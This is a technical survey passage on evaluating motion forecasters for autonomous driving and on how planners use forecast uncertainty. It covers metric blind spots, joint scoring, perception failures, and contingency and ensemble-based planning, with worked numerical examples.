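### When the ego vehicle changes the scene

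The ego vehicle's own actions can break exchangeability. Suppose developers collect the held-out errors while the car drives with an old planner that rarely yields, then give the new regions to a planner that slows down whenever a region overlaps its path. Oncoming drivers now see larger gaps and turn more often, so the new errors come from different situations. The old radius may be too small, even though the forecaster hasn't changed.

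Successive forecasts from one drive are also related, because a driver who behaves unusually can cause many large errors in a row. *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection* (2026) handles this by calibrating on the worst score from each drive. Forecasts within a drive can then depend on each other in any way, and only the drives need to be exchangeable. A hundred drives provide only a hundred scores, even if they contain thousands of forecasts.

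The method certifies how much clearance the ego vehicle will have along its chosen path. The procedure for choosing that path must be the same during calibration and on the road, and developers can't adjust it in response to the calibration results. If they change the planner, they need to collect new drives and calibrate again.

Adaptive conformal methods instead update the region while the car drives. In one simple form,

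new radius = old radius + γ × (m − 0.1),

where m is 1 if the agent ended up outside the region and 0 if it stayed inside. With γ = 1 metre, the radius grows by 0.9 metres after each failure and shrinks by 0.1 metres after each success. Over N forecasts, the failure rate is exactly 10% plus the total change in the radius divided by γN. If the radius grows by 5 metres over 1,000 forecasts, the failure rate is 10.5%. This calculation does not require exchangeability, so it still holds when the ego vehicle influences other drivers.

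Shu and colleagues propose an online version, which they have not tested, in which roadside sensors record what each agent did and the program updates the regions from those recordings. Any such update has to wait until the end of the forecast horizon, so with six-second forecasts, a failure is detected six seconds after the forecast is made. The long-run rate also doesn't show when the failures happen. A car could have the intended 100 failures in 1,000 forecasts, all at junctions where another driver turned across its path.

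## Which dangerous errors does a miss rate fail to register?

A forecaster can have a low miss rate and still make errors that could cause a crash. To decide whether a case is a miss, an evaluator usually takes the closest of the K predicted trajectories, compares its endpoint with one recorded future, and checks only whether the distance exceeds a limit. This leaves out the other predicted trajectories, the path to the endpoint, other futures that could have happened, and the size of the error, all of which matter for planning.

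### One good guess among six

A miss rate can count a prediction as a hit even when the forecaster gave the correct trajectory a very low probability. Suppose a pedestrian is standing at the kerb ahead of the ego vehicle. The forecaster predicts five trajectories along the pavement, with a combined probability of 99%, and one into the road, with a probability of 1%. If the pedestrian steps into the road and the sixth trajectory ends close enough to their actual position, the prediction counts as a hit. But a planner that ignores trajectories with probabilities below 2% would have kept driving at the same speed.

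If one of six predicted trajectories is close enough to the actual path to avoid a miss, the other five don't affect the miss rate, even if they run through a wall. But if they cross the ego vehicle's lane, the planner might brake for a pedestrian who was never going to enter it.

Extra guesses can therefore improve a score without making the forecaster better. In their 2021 test, Ettinger and colleagues found that minADE kept falling as they added trajectories while mAP levelled off, and they call the improvement in minADE artificial.

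The number of guesses allowed can even reverse the ranking of forecasters. In *Pedestrian motion prediction evaluation for urban autonomous driving*, Zabolotnii, Muhammad and Muhammad replayed about four hours of sensor recordings from a car in Tartu, Estonia, through a complete set of driving software. They tested four learned pedestrian forecasters and a simple rule that assumes constant velocity. The table gives the endpoint error after 4.8 seconds for the best of K trajectories, averaged over forecasts updated every 0.4 seconds.

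| Forecaster | K = 1 | K = 5 | K = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 2.97 m | – | – |
| PECNet | 3.28 m | 3.02 m | 2.85 m |
| SGNet | 3.48 m | 2.65 m | 2.46 m |
| GATraj | 3.59 m | 2.01 m | 1.56 m |
| MUSE-VAE | 5.21 m | 3.74 m | too slow |

When limited to one predicted trajectory, every learned forecaster did worse than constant velocity. With ten, GATraj's error was about half that of constant velocity, which still made only one prediction. The learned forecasters were at a disadvantage because the researchers used versions trained on other datasets and many pedestrians in Tartu were standing still. PECNet and SGNet also don't assign probabilities to their trajectories, so their single trajectory was chosen at random.

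Zabolotnii and colleagues also relay the theoretical objection that a forecaster trained to minimise the best-of-K error learns the square root of the true distribution instead of the distribution itself. If 90% of pedestrians go straight on and 10% turn, the square roots are in a ratio of 3 to 1, so a quarter of the guesses would go to the turn. This helps to cover rare futures, but a planner that treated the share of guesses as a probability would overestimate the turn by a factor of 2.5.

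Metrics that use the probability a model assigns to each trajectory, such as mAP and brier-minFDE, partly fix this problem. Reporting the error for K = 1 next to the error for K = 6 also helps and requires no new metric.

### The path before the endpoint

An oncoming car pulls out around a parked van. Around 2 seconds into the forecast, it is 3 metres into the ego vehicle's lane for about a second, and then it returns to its own lane. If the two cars started 56 metres apart and each drove at 50 km/h, they would meet after 2 seconds. The forecaster predicted that the oncoming car would stay in its lane throughout, but the Argoverse rule counts this forecast as a hit because the predicted endpoint is 1 metre from the real one.

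Average error barely reflects the problem either. An error of 3 metres for one second of a six-second forecast adds only 0.5 metres to the average. Waymo's evaluation checks forecasts only at 3, 5 and 8 seconds, and the car could be back in its lane at those times. The nuScenes rule limits the largest error at any step, so it would count this forecast as a miss.

A displacement error also compares only single points (Shridhar, Ma and colleagues, 2020, *Beelines*), so it leaves out an object's shape and orientation. A forecast for a 12-metre bus could get the centre exactly right and the heading wrong by 15 degrees. The endpoint error would be zero, but the front of the bus would be 6 × sin 15°, or about 1.6 metres, to one side of where the forecast put it.

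### Errors that matter to the ego vehicle and errors that don't

Distance alone does not show whether an error puts a car in the ego vehicle's way. Suppose a car 1.9 metres wide is forecast to be in the middle of its 3.5-metre lane, but ends up 1.9 metres closer to the ego vehicle's lane. Its near side is then 0.95 + 1.9 = 2.85 metres from the centre of its own lane. The lane line is 1.75 metres from the centre, so the car is 1.1 metres into the ego vehicle's lane.

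An ego vehicle of the same width, driving in the middle of that lane, has 0.8 metres between its side and the line. The two cars would overlap by 0.3 metres, yet the forecast counts as a hit under a 2-metre rule. Waymo's limits for a fast car would count it as a miss at 3 and 5 seconds but a hit at 8 seconds.

A miss rate can also register harmless errors. For example, a car that has already passed the ego vehicle and is driving away might get 6 metres further than forecast. That is a miss under the 2-metre rule, although the ego vehicle has no reason to do anything differently.

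Between 2020 and 2022, three research groups tried to build this difference into the way forecasts are scored or trained. Shridhar and colleagues, at Uber's self-driving unit, started from a fixed set of paths that the ego vehicle might take, which they called beelines. Each has a constant acceleration and a slightly different heading, and bends with the road. For every position on every path, they calculated

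risk = Σ r × e × o × u / Σ r × e,

where r is the probability that the ego vehicle would reach the position, e is the probability that no real object blocks the way there, o is the probability that a real road user occupies it, and u is the probability that no forecast would have made the ego vehicle stop in time.

For example, a path has three equally likely positions, and a real car occupies the second. The third is out of reach behind the car, so only the first two count. If the forecaster predicted nothing at the second position, the risk is (1/3) / (2/3) = 0.5, and if it predicted the car correctly, the risk is zero. A companion measure for comfort gives the share of free space that forecasts block needlessly, so it penalizes absurd predicted trajectories, which a miss rate does not.

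To test the risk measure, Shridhar and colleagues took 99 difficult scenes from real driving and shortened the forecasts. In simulation, 18 of the scenes then had unsafe outcomes, involving 27 pedestrians or cyclists. Four of the ten agents with the highest risk scores were among those 27, well above the share when agents were ranked by displacement error.

The same error can rank very differently by displacement and by risk. In one case, the forecaster expected a person to continue along the pavement, but the person stepped into the street. This was only the 120th worst error for a pedestrian or cyclist by displacement at 3 seconds, but the 9th worst by risk. In another case, a cyclist left the road altogether, which was the 3rd worst error by displacement but the 108th worst by risk. But the test covers only one artificial kind of failure, and the risk measure might do less well on the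 varied mistakes of a normal forecaster.

Ivanovic and Pavone (2021), in *Rethinking Trajectory Forecasting Evaluation*, kept the usual error measures but weighted them. Their method has three steps:

1. A program learns a cost function from recorded driving, which gives a high cost to plans that human drivers avoid.
2. It calculates how much the cost of the ego vehicle's plan changes when an agent's forecast position moves slightly. This is the agent's sensitivity, g.
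3. It multiplies the agent's forecasting error by a weight that depends on g.

They demonstrated the method in a simulated head-on encounter with two forecasts that had identical errors. One veered into the ego vehicle's path and had a sensitivity of 0.90. The other steered away and had 0.21. The true future had 0.57. With the weight 1 + max(0, g − 0.57), the first forecast's error counts 1.33 times and the second's counts once. (The paper puts the difference at 25%, which is how much lower the second score is than the first.)

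Oddly, this weight increases the penalty for a forecast that veers into the ego vehicle's path, which is a false alarm that would make a planner take avoiding action. A forecast that steers away understates the danger, but its error gets no extra weight. Ivanovic and Pavone offer other weights and present the work as a proof of concept. No weight can make a miss rate reflect the error in the lane example above, because a hit counts as zero and multiplying leaves it at zero.

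The third group changed the training instead of the score. McAllister, Wulfe and colleagues (2022), in *Control-Aware Prediction Objectives for Autonomous Driving*, compare a pedestrian ahead of the ego vehicle with one behind it. Ordinary training treats errors for the two as equally important. In one version of their method, the program takes a recorded scene, replaces one agent's real trajectory with a forecast one, and runs the planner on both. The weight for agent n is

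wₙ = maxₖ ‖u − ûₙₖ‖,

where u is the planner's output for the real trajectories and ûₙₖ is its output with the k-th forecast for that agent. If swapping the pedestrian ahead changes the planned braking by 2 m/s² and swapping the one behind changes nothing, their weights are 2 and 0. A second version estimates the weights with a network that learns to imitate the planner, so it doesn't have to run the planner during training.

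Neither main leaderboard adopted these ideas for its ranking. Argoverse 2 uses brier-minFDE and Waymo uses soft mAP, and both count an error the same whether the agent is approaching the ego vehicle or driving away. Closed-loop tests, which have their own section, now serve much of the same purpose. Kaul and colleagues' work on perception errors, described below, also tries to score errors by their consequences.

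### Futures that cannot happen together

A forecaster can be right about each agent but never about both in the same future. Suppose two friends are walking side by side towards a fork in a path. The forecaster predicts one future in which the first friend goes left and the second goes right, and another in which they swap. In the recording, both go left. A score computed separately for each friend is perfect, because each friend goes left in one of the predicted futures, even though neither future has them both going left.

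Weng, Hoshino and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Metrics Matter*, measured how much this flatters forecasters. If dₙₖ is the endpoint error for agent n in joint future k, the two ways of scoring N agents are

separate error = (1/N) × Σₙ minₖ dₙₖ

joint error = minₖ (1/N) × Σₙ dₙₖ.

Separate and joint errors differ only in whether the evaluator chooses the best future for each agent or for the whole scene. Suppose a model predicts several futures for two friends at a fork in a path, and each future places one friend correctly and the other on the wrong branch, 4 metres away. If each friend is placed correctly in at least one future, their separate error is 0, but their joint error is (0 + 4) / 2 = 2 metres.

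Weng and colleagues tested nine forecasters on ETH/UCY, a set of pedestrian recordings from above, with K = 20 and a horizon of 4.8 seconds. Joint errors were often about twice the separate ones. These are the endpoint errors for four of the nine:

| Forecaster | Separate error | Joint error |
|---|---|---|
| MemoNet | 0.36 m | 0.87 m |
| AgentFormer | 0.39 m | 0.75 m |
| View Vertically | 0.40 m | 0.73 m |
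| AgentFormer with joint training | 0.41 m | 0.67 m |

The order of these four is exactly reversed. For the last entry, Weng and colleagues added a term to AgentFormer's training loss that rewards the best future for the whole scene. This slightly increased the separate error but reduced the joint error by 10%.

Joint training also made the forecasts more physically plausible by reducing collisions between pedestrians. In ordinary AgentFormer's forecasts, 6.3% of pedestrians came within 20 centimetres of another pedestrian. Joint training lowered that to 5.3%, still about ten times the 0.5% rate in the recordings.

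The joint error probably exaggerates the problem in crowds. In the quietest scenes, which averaged 1.4 pedestrians, AgentFormer's endpoint error was 0.75 metres when pedestrians were scored separately and 0.79 metres when they were scored jointly. In the busiest scenes, which averaged 25.7 pedestrians, the errors were 0.45 and 1.31 metres. Twenty joint futures can't cover every combination of choices by 25 people, and many of those people don't affect each other's movements. If two strangers are at opposite ends of a square, it is reasonable to combine any forecast for one with any forecast for the other. Waymo's joint miss rate avoids most of this difficulty because it scores only pairs of agents that interact.

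### Road users that the sensors never found

A forecasting benchmark supplies the past track of every agent it scores, but on the road the forecaster receives tracks only for agents that perception has detected. If perception detects 60 of 100 road users and the forecaster misses 6 of those 60, the miss rate over the detected road users is 10%. But 46 of the 100 have no usable forecast, including 40 that the planner does not receive as obstacles at all.

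Xu, Chambon and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Motion Forecasting with Real-World Perception Inputs*, used nuScenes to test the effect. They fed forecasters the output of real detection and tracking software instead of the dataset's labels, and matched detections to real vehicles within 2 metres. Their miss rate covers only matched vehicles and uses a 4-metre miss threshold. They compared it with mAPf, a form of average precision in which a forecast counts as correct only if the detection is also correct. The results below are for LaPred, a forecaster that uses past tracks and lanes.

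| Source of the tracks | Undetected vehicles | Miss rate | mAPf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset labels | 0 | 11.5% | 0.757 |
| CenterPoint, lidar | 5,090 | 15.1% | 0.285 |
| VoxelNext, lidar | 5,283 | 16.6% | 0.317 |
| MUTR3D, cameras | 6,727 | 15.0% | 0.198 |
| ViP3D, cameras | 6,947 | 15.5% | 0.142 |

The second column counts a vehicle again in each frame where the software fails to detect it. With MUTR3D, the miss rate rose by only 3.5 percentage points, while mAPf fell by almost three quarters. ViP3D failed to detect far more vehicles than VoxelNext, yet LaPred had a lower miss rate with ViP3D. Vehicles that are hard to detect may also be hard to forecast, so failing to detect them can make the remaining set easier to forecast.

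Several kinds of failure contribute to the fall in mAPf. To separate them, Xu and colleagues added artificial errors to clean tracks and found that wrong positions did the most damage and mixed-up identities did less. They did not simulate vehicles that go undetected at the moment of the forecast, because the forecast would obviously fail completely. Training LaPred further on real perception output raised mAPf by only 0.01 to 0.02.

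Peri, Luiten and colleagues (2022) introduced the measure mAPf in *Forecasting from LiDAR via Future Object Detection* after finding a loophole in earlier scores for models that forecast directly from sensor data. Those scores averaged the displacement error over the model's most confident detections, up to a fixed share of all objects, such as 60%. More than 60% of the cars in nuScenes are parked, so a model could beat every earlier method by assigning its highest confidence to parked cars and predicting that they would stay still. The scores also did not penalize a model for detecting cars that did not exist.

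Under mAPf, a phantom car or a wrong forecast counts as a false positive, and an undetected car lowers recall. Peri and colleagues also average the result over parked cars, cars moving in a straight line, and cars that turn or change speed, so parked cars make up only a third of the score.

Some robustness tests only partly cover perception failures. *Learning to Predict Vehicle Trajectories with Model-based Planning* (2021) deleted random points from the past tracks and retrained three forecasters to cope with the gaps. The miss rate of the paper's own model rose by only 3.6% in relative terms, while those of the other two rose by 30% to 40%. But the test always kept the latest point, so it never simulated losing an agent completely. The Tartu test takes its ground truth from the car's own detection and tracking, so a pedestrian the detector never found is also missing from the score.

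Late detection is a milder form of the same problem. Zabolotnii and colleagues report that their software often detected pedestrians only when they were very close to the car, too late to build up the full 3.2 seconds of position history. With two past positions instead of eight, SGNet's average error for the best of five trajectories rose from 1.39 to 2.19 metres, while GATraj's rose only from 1.13 to 1.28 metres.

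Developers have since integrated detection and forecasting more closely. Wang and colleagues describe DeTra, a 2024 model that treats them as a single task of refining trajectories, so that no information is lost in a separate tracking step.

Detection errors also differ in how much they matter. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, score an undetected object by the braking it would demand. For an object moving at constant speed, the required deceleration is

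a = Δv² / (2 × (R − Δv × t)),

where Δv is the speed at which the ego vehicle is closing in, R is the distance and t is a reaction time of 0.3 seconds. For a stationary car and an ego vehicle at 14 m/s (about 50 km/h), that is 1.8 m/s² at a distance of 60 metres and 3.8 m/s² at 30 metres. The score for the whole event is the highest value reached while the object remains undetected. For phantom objects, they instead add up the speed that the ego vehicle would lose by braking for nothing. One phantom lasted 19 seconds and would have cost 7.2 m/s, or 26 km/h.

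Kaul and colleagues examined errors on nuScenes and Argoverse 2 and found that between 65% and 93% fell below their thresholds for a critical error. A plain count of undetected objects would give those errors the same weight as the critical ones. Their method does not account for lanes, so it can flag a car that would never enter the ego vehicle's path, and they say it does not replace closed-loop testing.

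### Dangers that did not happen to occur

A recording shows only one of the futures that could have happened. If a driver approaching an amber light could reasonably stop or continue, a forecaster that predicts a single trajectory will be wrong about many such drivers, even if each prediction is sensible. Allowing it to predict several trajectories solves that problem but leaves a more dangerous one.

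Suppose 2% of pedestrians waiting at a certain kind of kerb step into the road. One forecaster always includes that possibility and another never does. In 1,000 recordings, about 20 pedestrians step out, and only the second forecaster misses them. In the other 980, both score a hit, although the second left out a real danger each time. Its miss rate is 2 percentage points higher for this group. If such pedestrians make up 1% of the test set, the overall difference is 0.02 percentage points, too small to notice on a leaderboard.

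Weng and colleagues note that evaluators can measure the precision and recall of a set of forecasts only with a dataset that shows several futures for the same past, such as Forking Paths. Real traffic can't be rerun, so evaluators usually pool many similar situations and check whether the stated probabilities match the observed frequencies, as described in the section on calibration. With 1,000 similar situations at a kerb, that check would expose the second forecaster, but few datasets have so many examples of a rare situation.

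### Just over the limit and far beyond it

An error of 2.1 metres and one of 20 metres each count as one miss. In Xu and colleagues' tests, AgentFormer's miss rate was only slightly higher with tracks from a smaller version of MUTR3D (46.3%) than with tracks from VoxelNext (42.6%), but its average endpoint error was 62% higher (7.15 metres compared with 4.41). The two sources detected different sets of vehicles, which may account for some of the gap.

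Publishing minFDE alongside the miss rate reveals these differences. An evaluator can also publish the error that only the worst 1% of cases exceed, which shows how bad the misses are without averaging them with thousands of ordinary cases.

### The case for a simple score

The miss rate's main advantage is its simplicity. An evaluator needs only the recordings, the submitted trajectories and a distance limit, so two laboratories with the same inputs will get the same number. Scores based on the consequences for driving require many more choices. For their risk measure, Shridhar and colleagues had to decide how sharply the ego vehicle might turn (up to 15 degrees), how hard it might accelerate or brake (up to 3 m/s²) and how finely to divide the road (into half-metre squares). A team with different assumptions could get a different ranking.

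Running the full driving software makes results harder to repeat. When Zabolotnii and colleagues replayed one recording 20 times, the forecasting errors varied with a standard deviation of 3% to 6%, because messages between the software's modules arrived with different delays. That variation is too large for a leaderboard on which entries differ by 1%.

Ivanovic and Pavone want scores to reflect consequences, but they argue against tying those scores to one planner. They discuss an earlier measure for object detectors, planning KL divergence, which compares the ego vehicle's plan based on detected objects with its plan based on the true ones. If this measure gets worse, a developer can't tell whether the detector or the planner is at fault. A better planner might also have coped with the same detection errors. McAllister and colleagues take the opposite view, arguing that a forecaster performs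 better on the road if developers train it for the planner it will work with.

Both positions are reasonable because they concern different decisions. Researchers comparing forecasting methods across laboratories need a score that does not change with the planner. A company about to deploy a particular car has only one planner to consider and little reason to ignore it.

Evaluators can also register some of these errors while keeping the formula simple. Xu and colleagues suggest reporting results by distance from the ego vehicle. Most benchmarks leave out this distance because they centre each scene on the agent being forecast. With it, evaluators could use the same recordings and 2-metre limit to calculate separate miss rates for cars 10 metres and 80 metres away.

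## How does a planner use a forecaster's uncertainty?

Suppose a pedestrian is standing at the kerb, and the planner can either brake or keep its speed. It assigns a penalty of 5 to braking, for lost time and discomfort, and 1,000 to a collision. If braking would prevent the collision, the planner should brake when the probability of a collision at its current speed exceeds 5 / 1,000 = 0.5%. With a forecast probability of 0.2%, keeping the speed has an expected penalty of 2, so the planner doesn't brake. If the true probability is 2%, the expected penalty is actually 20, four times the penalty for braking.

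A wrong probability matters only if it changes the planner's decision. If a forecaster gives 0.01% when the truth is 0.1%, it is wrong by a factor of ten, but the planner should keep its speed either way. The planner therefore needs accurate probabilities most around 0.5%, where its decision changes. These are hard to check because only about 5 of every 1,000 forecasts of 0.5% should come true, with a standard error of 2.2.

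### Averaging the cost over modes

With several modes, the planner calculates the cost of each candidate path under each mode and weights the results by the modes' probabilities. Suppose a cyclist ahead will probably ride straight on but might swerve around a pothole:

| Ego vehicle's path | Cost if the cyclist goes straight (95%) | Cost if the cyclist swerves (5%) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
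| Overtake at the usual distance | 0 | 200 | 10 |
| Overtake with a wider gap | 3 | 23 | 4 |
| Stay behind | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Overtaking with the wider gap has the lowest expected cost. A planner that considered only the most likely mode would overtake at the usual distance, and one that considered only the worst mode would stay behind.

*Uncertainty-Aware Prediction and Application in Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Shao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) compares these three rules. Its planner multiplies the probability of a collision by its harm, which depends on the masses of the colliding objects, their relative speed and the angle of impact. It adds penalties for leaving the road, missing the target speed and straying from the route. At every step it compares 225 ordinary paths and 16 emergency manoeuvres, drives the first step of the best one, and plans again.

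### Limits on the probability of a collision

An expected-cost planner can accept more danger if it saves enough time. A chance constraint prevents this by setting a maximum probability of collision, ε. The planner then chooses the cheapest path that satisfies

P(collision) ≤ ε.

In the cyclist example, suppose a swerve would lead to a collision in 20% of cases if the car passes at the usual distance and 2% if it leaves a wider gap. With a 5% chance of a swerve, the overall collision probabilities are 5% × 20% = 1% and 5% × 2% = 0.1%. A limit of 0.5% rules out passing at the usual distance, and a limit of 0.05% rules out both passes, so the car stays behind the cyclist.

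*Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the limit on collision probability to the whole future drive. Planners can't solve this problem exactly because the number of possible sequences of events grows too quickly, so they approximate it over a few seconds. Small risks then add up over the drive. A car that took the full risk allowed by a 0.1% limit at each of 100 separate junctions would have a 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ = 9.5% chance of at least one collision.

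### Plans that share a start and then branch

A planner often doesn't have to commit immediately to one prediction of what an agent will do. Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 14 m/s (about 50 km/h) and can brake at up to 6 m/s². A pedestrian may step onto a crossing 30 metres ahead, and the pedestrian's choice will be clear in one second.

| First second | Speed after 1 s | Distance left | Braking then needed to stop |
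|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 14 m/s | 16 m | 6.1 m/s² |
| Slow at 1 m/s² | 13 m/s | 16.5 m | 5.1 m/s² |
| Start a steady stop | 10.7 m/s | 17.6 m | 3.3 m/s² |

A vehicle that keeps its speed has too little room to stop if the pedestrian steps into the road. Slowing gently leaves it able to stop or continue, and reduces its speed by only 1 m/s if the pedestrian stays on the kerb.

In contingency planning, the planner builds a tree of paths, with one branch for each possible future, and minimises their weighted cost. Each branch must be safe in its own future, and all branches must use the same steering and braking until the car can tell the futures apart. The car carries out only the first action before building a new tree.

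Because every branch has to be safe, a mode's probability affects comfort and travel time but not whether the car leaves room to stop, so poor calibration does less harm than in an expected-cost planner. A missing mode does more harm because the planner has no branch for it. The miss rate is therefore more relevant to this use of a forecast than to the others.

Probabilities still matter when the planner decides whether to drop a branch. Zheng and colleagues give the example of treating another car's cut-in as certain once its predicted probability exceeds 95%, and warn that this depends on the forecaster's calibration. An overconfident forecaster could make the planner drop the alternative branch too early.

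Planners also differ in how much weight they give an unlikely branch. *Interaction and Decision Making-aware Motion Planning using Branch Model Predictive Control* (2023) compares two versions of a planner for a car approaching a traffic light that might be red. One drives as if the light were green but keeps enough room to stop. The other weights both outcomes. They performed similarly when red was unlikely, but the weighted version did better when red was more likely. It slowed down earlier, which made stopping more comfortable but increased travel time.

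The length of the shared start matters too. *MARC* (2023) calculates the latest time at which the futures diverge and branches then. *Reachability-Based Contingency Planning against Multi-Modal Predictions with Branch MPC* (2025) also postpones commitment, using one plan that satisfies every selected scenario until the branching point.

### Worst-case planning over a region

A planner can also ignore probabilities and avoid every place an agent could reach. If a car ahead can brake or accelerate at up to 4 m/s², after one second it could be up to 2 metres ahead of or behind a constant-speed forecast. After three seconds it could be up to 18 metres off in either direction, and avoiding that whole range can block a lane. A conformal region is usually smaller, but it allows for a specified rate of failures, in which the agent ends up outside the region.

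Zheng and colleagues note that worst-case methods can give rigorous guarantees but can also cause the "frozen robot problem", in which no path seems safe enough and the vehicle stops. A planner can compromise by planning for the worst case only over a short period, while the region is still small. *CogDrive* (2025) calculates a short emergency trajectory intended to be safe under all predicted modes and combines it with longer-term planning.

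### Known futures and unfamiliar scenes

Branching works well for aleatoric uncertainty. If half the drivers at a junction turn left and half turn right, the planner can prepare for both and wait to see which way the car goes.

Epistemic uncertainty makes the list of branches unreliable. If the forecaster was never trained on a long lorry swinging wide before a turn, all its modes may be wrong, and changing their probabilities won't help. The planner needs a response that doesn't depend on a correct forecast, such as slowing down or widening its margins. Braking at 6 m/s², a vehicle needs 16.3 metres to stop from 14 m/s but only 8.3 metres from 10 m/s.

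Distelzweig and colleagues suggest that high epistemic uncertainty could also prompt a human takeover. A car without a human driver needs an automatic fallback, such as braking to a stop. In a common design, a supervisor lets the normal planner drive while the safety margin is large enough and switches to a backup manoeuvre when it isn't. The switch has to come early, because if a pedestrian steps out 12 metres ahead of a car travelling at 14 m/s, full braking can't prevent a collision, even with an instant reaction.

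Zheng and colleagues find that planners often handle physical hazards with formal guarantees, while protection against unfamiliar situations still relies mainly on testing. Planners depend on the forecaster to separate the two kinds of uncertainty, which current methods do imperfectly.

### Robust Imitative Planning

Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, built a planner around epistemic uncertainty. Their method, Robust Imitative Planning, trains an ensemble to estimate how likely an expert driver would be to follow a given path. The ensemble therefore judges the ego vehicle's own plans instead of forecasting each agent. If qₘ(y | x) is model m's density for plan y in scene x, the cautious version chooses the plan that maximises

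minₘ log qₘ(y | x),

which is the score from the most pessimistic model. Another version maximises the average score. In both, the planner also favours plans that lead towards the destination. Suppose three models score two plans:

| Plan | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp turn | −1 | −1 | −9 | −3.7 | −9 |
| Gentle turn | −4 | −4 | −4 | −4 | −4 |

The average favours the sharp turn, while the worst-case rule rejects it because one model considers it very unlike expert driving.

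Filos and colleagues trained the models in one town in the CARLA simulator and tested them on road layouts that the town didn't have. The table shows the share of trips completed without an infraction, based on 40 to 70 trips per column.

| Method | Unusual turns | Hills | Roundabouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 74% | 70% | 20% |
| Most optimistic model | 69% | 75% | 6% |
| Average of the models | 84% | 98% | 38% |
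| Most pessimistic model | 87% | 88% | 42% |

The ensemble helped most on hills and roundabouts. The gain on unusual turns is less certain because the standard errors were 11 to 14 percentage points. Even the best version failed on 58% of roundabout trips, so avoiding plans the models disagreed about was often not enough.

For such cases, the researchers added a fallback. When the models' disagreement about the chosen plan exceeded a threshold, the car requested a path from an expert (CARLA's autopilot in the tests) and learned from it. Success rates rose with the number of demonstrations, though the method can forget what it learned earlier. *Mimir* (2025) criticizes the resources needed to deploy such ensembles.

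### Combining three kinds of uncertainty

Shao and colleagues returned the ensemble to the forecaster. Their short-term and long-term aleatoric uncertainty correspond roughly to uncertainty about execution and about intention. Five networks each forecast four modes, and the planner works in three steps:

1. It calculates the risk of a path for each mode of each network, using the spread around that mode.
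2. It combines the four risks from each network, normally by taking the highest.
3. It combines the five networks' results, by taking either the average or the highest.

The experiments used 2,000 scenarios from CommonRoad, a planning benchmark with motorways, intersections and T-junctions, with a fifth of them kept for testing. The speeds are presumably in metres per second.

| Uncertainty used in planning | Collision rate | Average speed |
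|---|---|---|
| None | 20.6% | 5.55 |
| Short-term | 15.4% | 5.66 |
| Short-term and long-term | 12.5% | 5.80 |
| Short-term and epistemic, highest risk | 10.7% | 5.75 |
| All three, highest risk | 8.3% | 5.88 |
| All three, average risk | 7.8% | 5.82 |

Using all three kinds cut collisions by more than 60%, while the average speed rose by about 5%. The drop in collisions is far too large to be chance, but the value of the last addition is less certain because the gap between 10.7% and 7.8% is only about a dozen scenarios.

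How the planner used the ensemble mattered more than whether it had one. When the planner merged the five forecasts into a single wider Gaussian, its collision rate was 14.6%, slightly worse than the 14.3% it had when it left out the disagreement between networks. Merging probably brought back the problem of averaging different futures. Keeping the five forecasts separate lowered the collision rate to between 10.7% and 13.8%, depending on how the planner combined the risks and checked for collisions.

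The modes' probabilities contributed little. With short-term and long-term uncertainty, weighting the modes by probability gave a collision rate of 14.1%, using only the most likely mode gave 14.3%, and using the riskiest mode gave 12.5%. In this test, having a dangerous mode among the predictions seems to have helped more than knowing its exact probability.

Epistemic uncertainty was especially useful when perception was poor. With hidden road users and heavy sensor noise, a planner that used both parts of aleatoric uncertainty had a collision rate of 18.0%, while one that also used epistemic uncertainty had a rate of 13.3%.

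### Needless braking and the car behind

The main objection to using uncertainty in planning is that a cautious car may stop for dangers that never appear. Hard braking can also cause a rear-end collision. Suppose the ego vehicle brakes from 14 m/s at 6 m/s², and a driver following at the same speed reacts after 1.5 seconds and brakes equally hard. The following driver needs a gap of 14 × 1.5 = 21 metres, so a car 14 metres behind will hit the ego vehicle.

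The clearest example of excessive caution is in *Centaur* (Sima, Chitta and colleagues, 2025). The team added a fallback to Hydra-MDP, an end-to-end model that scores thousands of possible ego paths. Whenever the model's uncertainty exceeded a threshold, the fallback replaced the model's chosen path with a predefined safe one. With the team's uncertainty measure, the score for avoiding at-fault collisions rose from 98.4 to 99.7, but the score for progress fell from 86.5 to 8.2 and the overall score fell from 90.3 to 64.2. The safety gain may also be overstated, because a car hit from behind while braking would presumably not count as at fault.

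That measure identified 62.8% of the scenes in which the model failed, and 73.6% of its classifications were correct. Since the model failed in 15.6% of scenes, the measure would also have given warnings in about 24% of the scenes without a failure, and only about a third of all warnings would have been right. Never warning would have been correct more often, in 84.4% of scenes. At these rates, the fallback would have replaced only 30% of paths, which could not have lowered average progress below about 56. The fallback must have replaced paths more often in the driving test, or the two tests differed in some other way.

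*Centaur* itself uses uncertainty to revise the choice of path instead of stopping the car. It slightly adjusts the network during driving to concentrate the scores on fewer directions. Progress stayed at 85.9 and the overall score rose to 92.6. But greater certainty doesn't guarantee a correct choice, and Sima and colleagues show a case in which the adjustment failed to correct a confident mistake.

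A milder fallback had a smaller effect. *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* tests a rule that makes the car brake when its 128 candidate plans differ too much in speed. In one set of CARLA routes, collisions with vehicles fell from 0.37 to 0.32 per kilometre. In denser traffic they fell from 1.10 to 1.02, but more trips ran out of time, and the overall driving score dropped from 62.6 to 61.9, a change well within the variation between runs. Simply driving slightly slower brought a similar improvement on the first set of routes, though with more timeouts.

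One reply to the objection is to include the risk of being hit from behind in the cost of braking. If a hard stop has a 0.5% chance of causing a rear-end collision that also costs 1,000, braking costs 10 instead of 5, and the threshold for braking rises from 0.5% to 1%. Shao and colleagues' planner could also accelerate away from danger, and did so in one scenario to avoid a following vehicle. However, they don't report rear-end collisions separately, and average speed can hide brief, needless braking.

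Contingency planning is another way to address this problem, because it lets the vehicle slow early and gently, which is less dangerous than stopping suddenly. If the ego vehicle in the rear-end example slowed at 2 m/s², the gap would shrink by only about 3.4 metres before the driver behind matched its speed.

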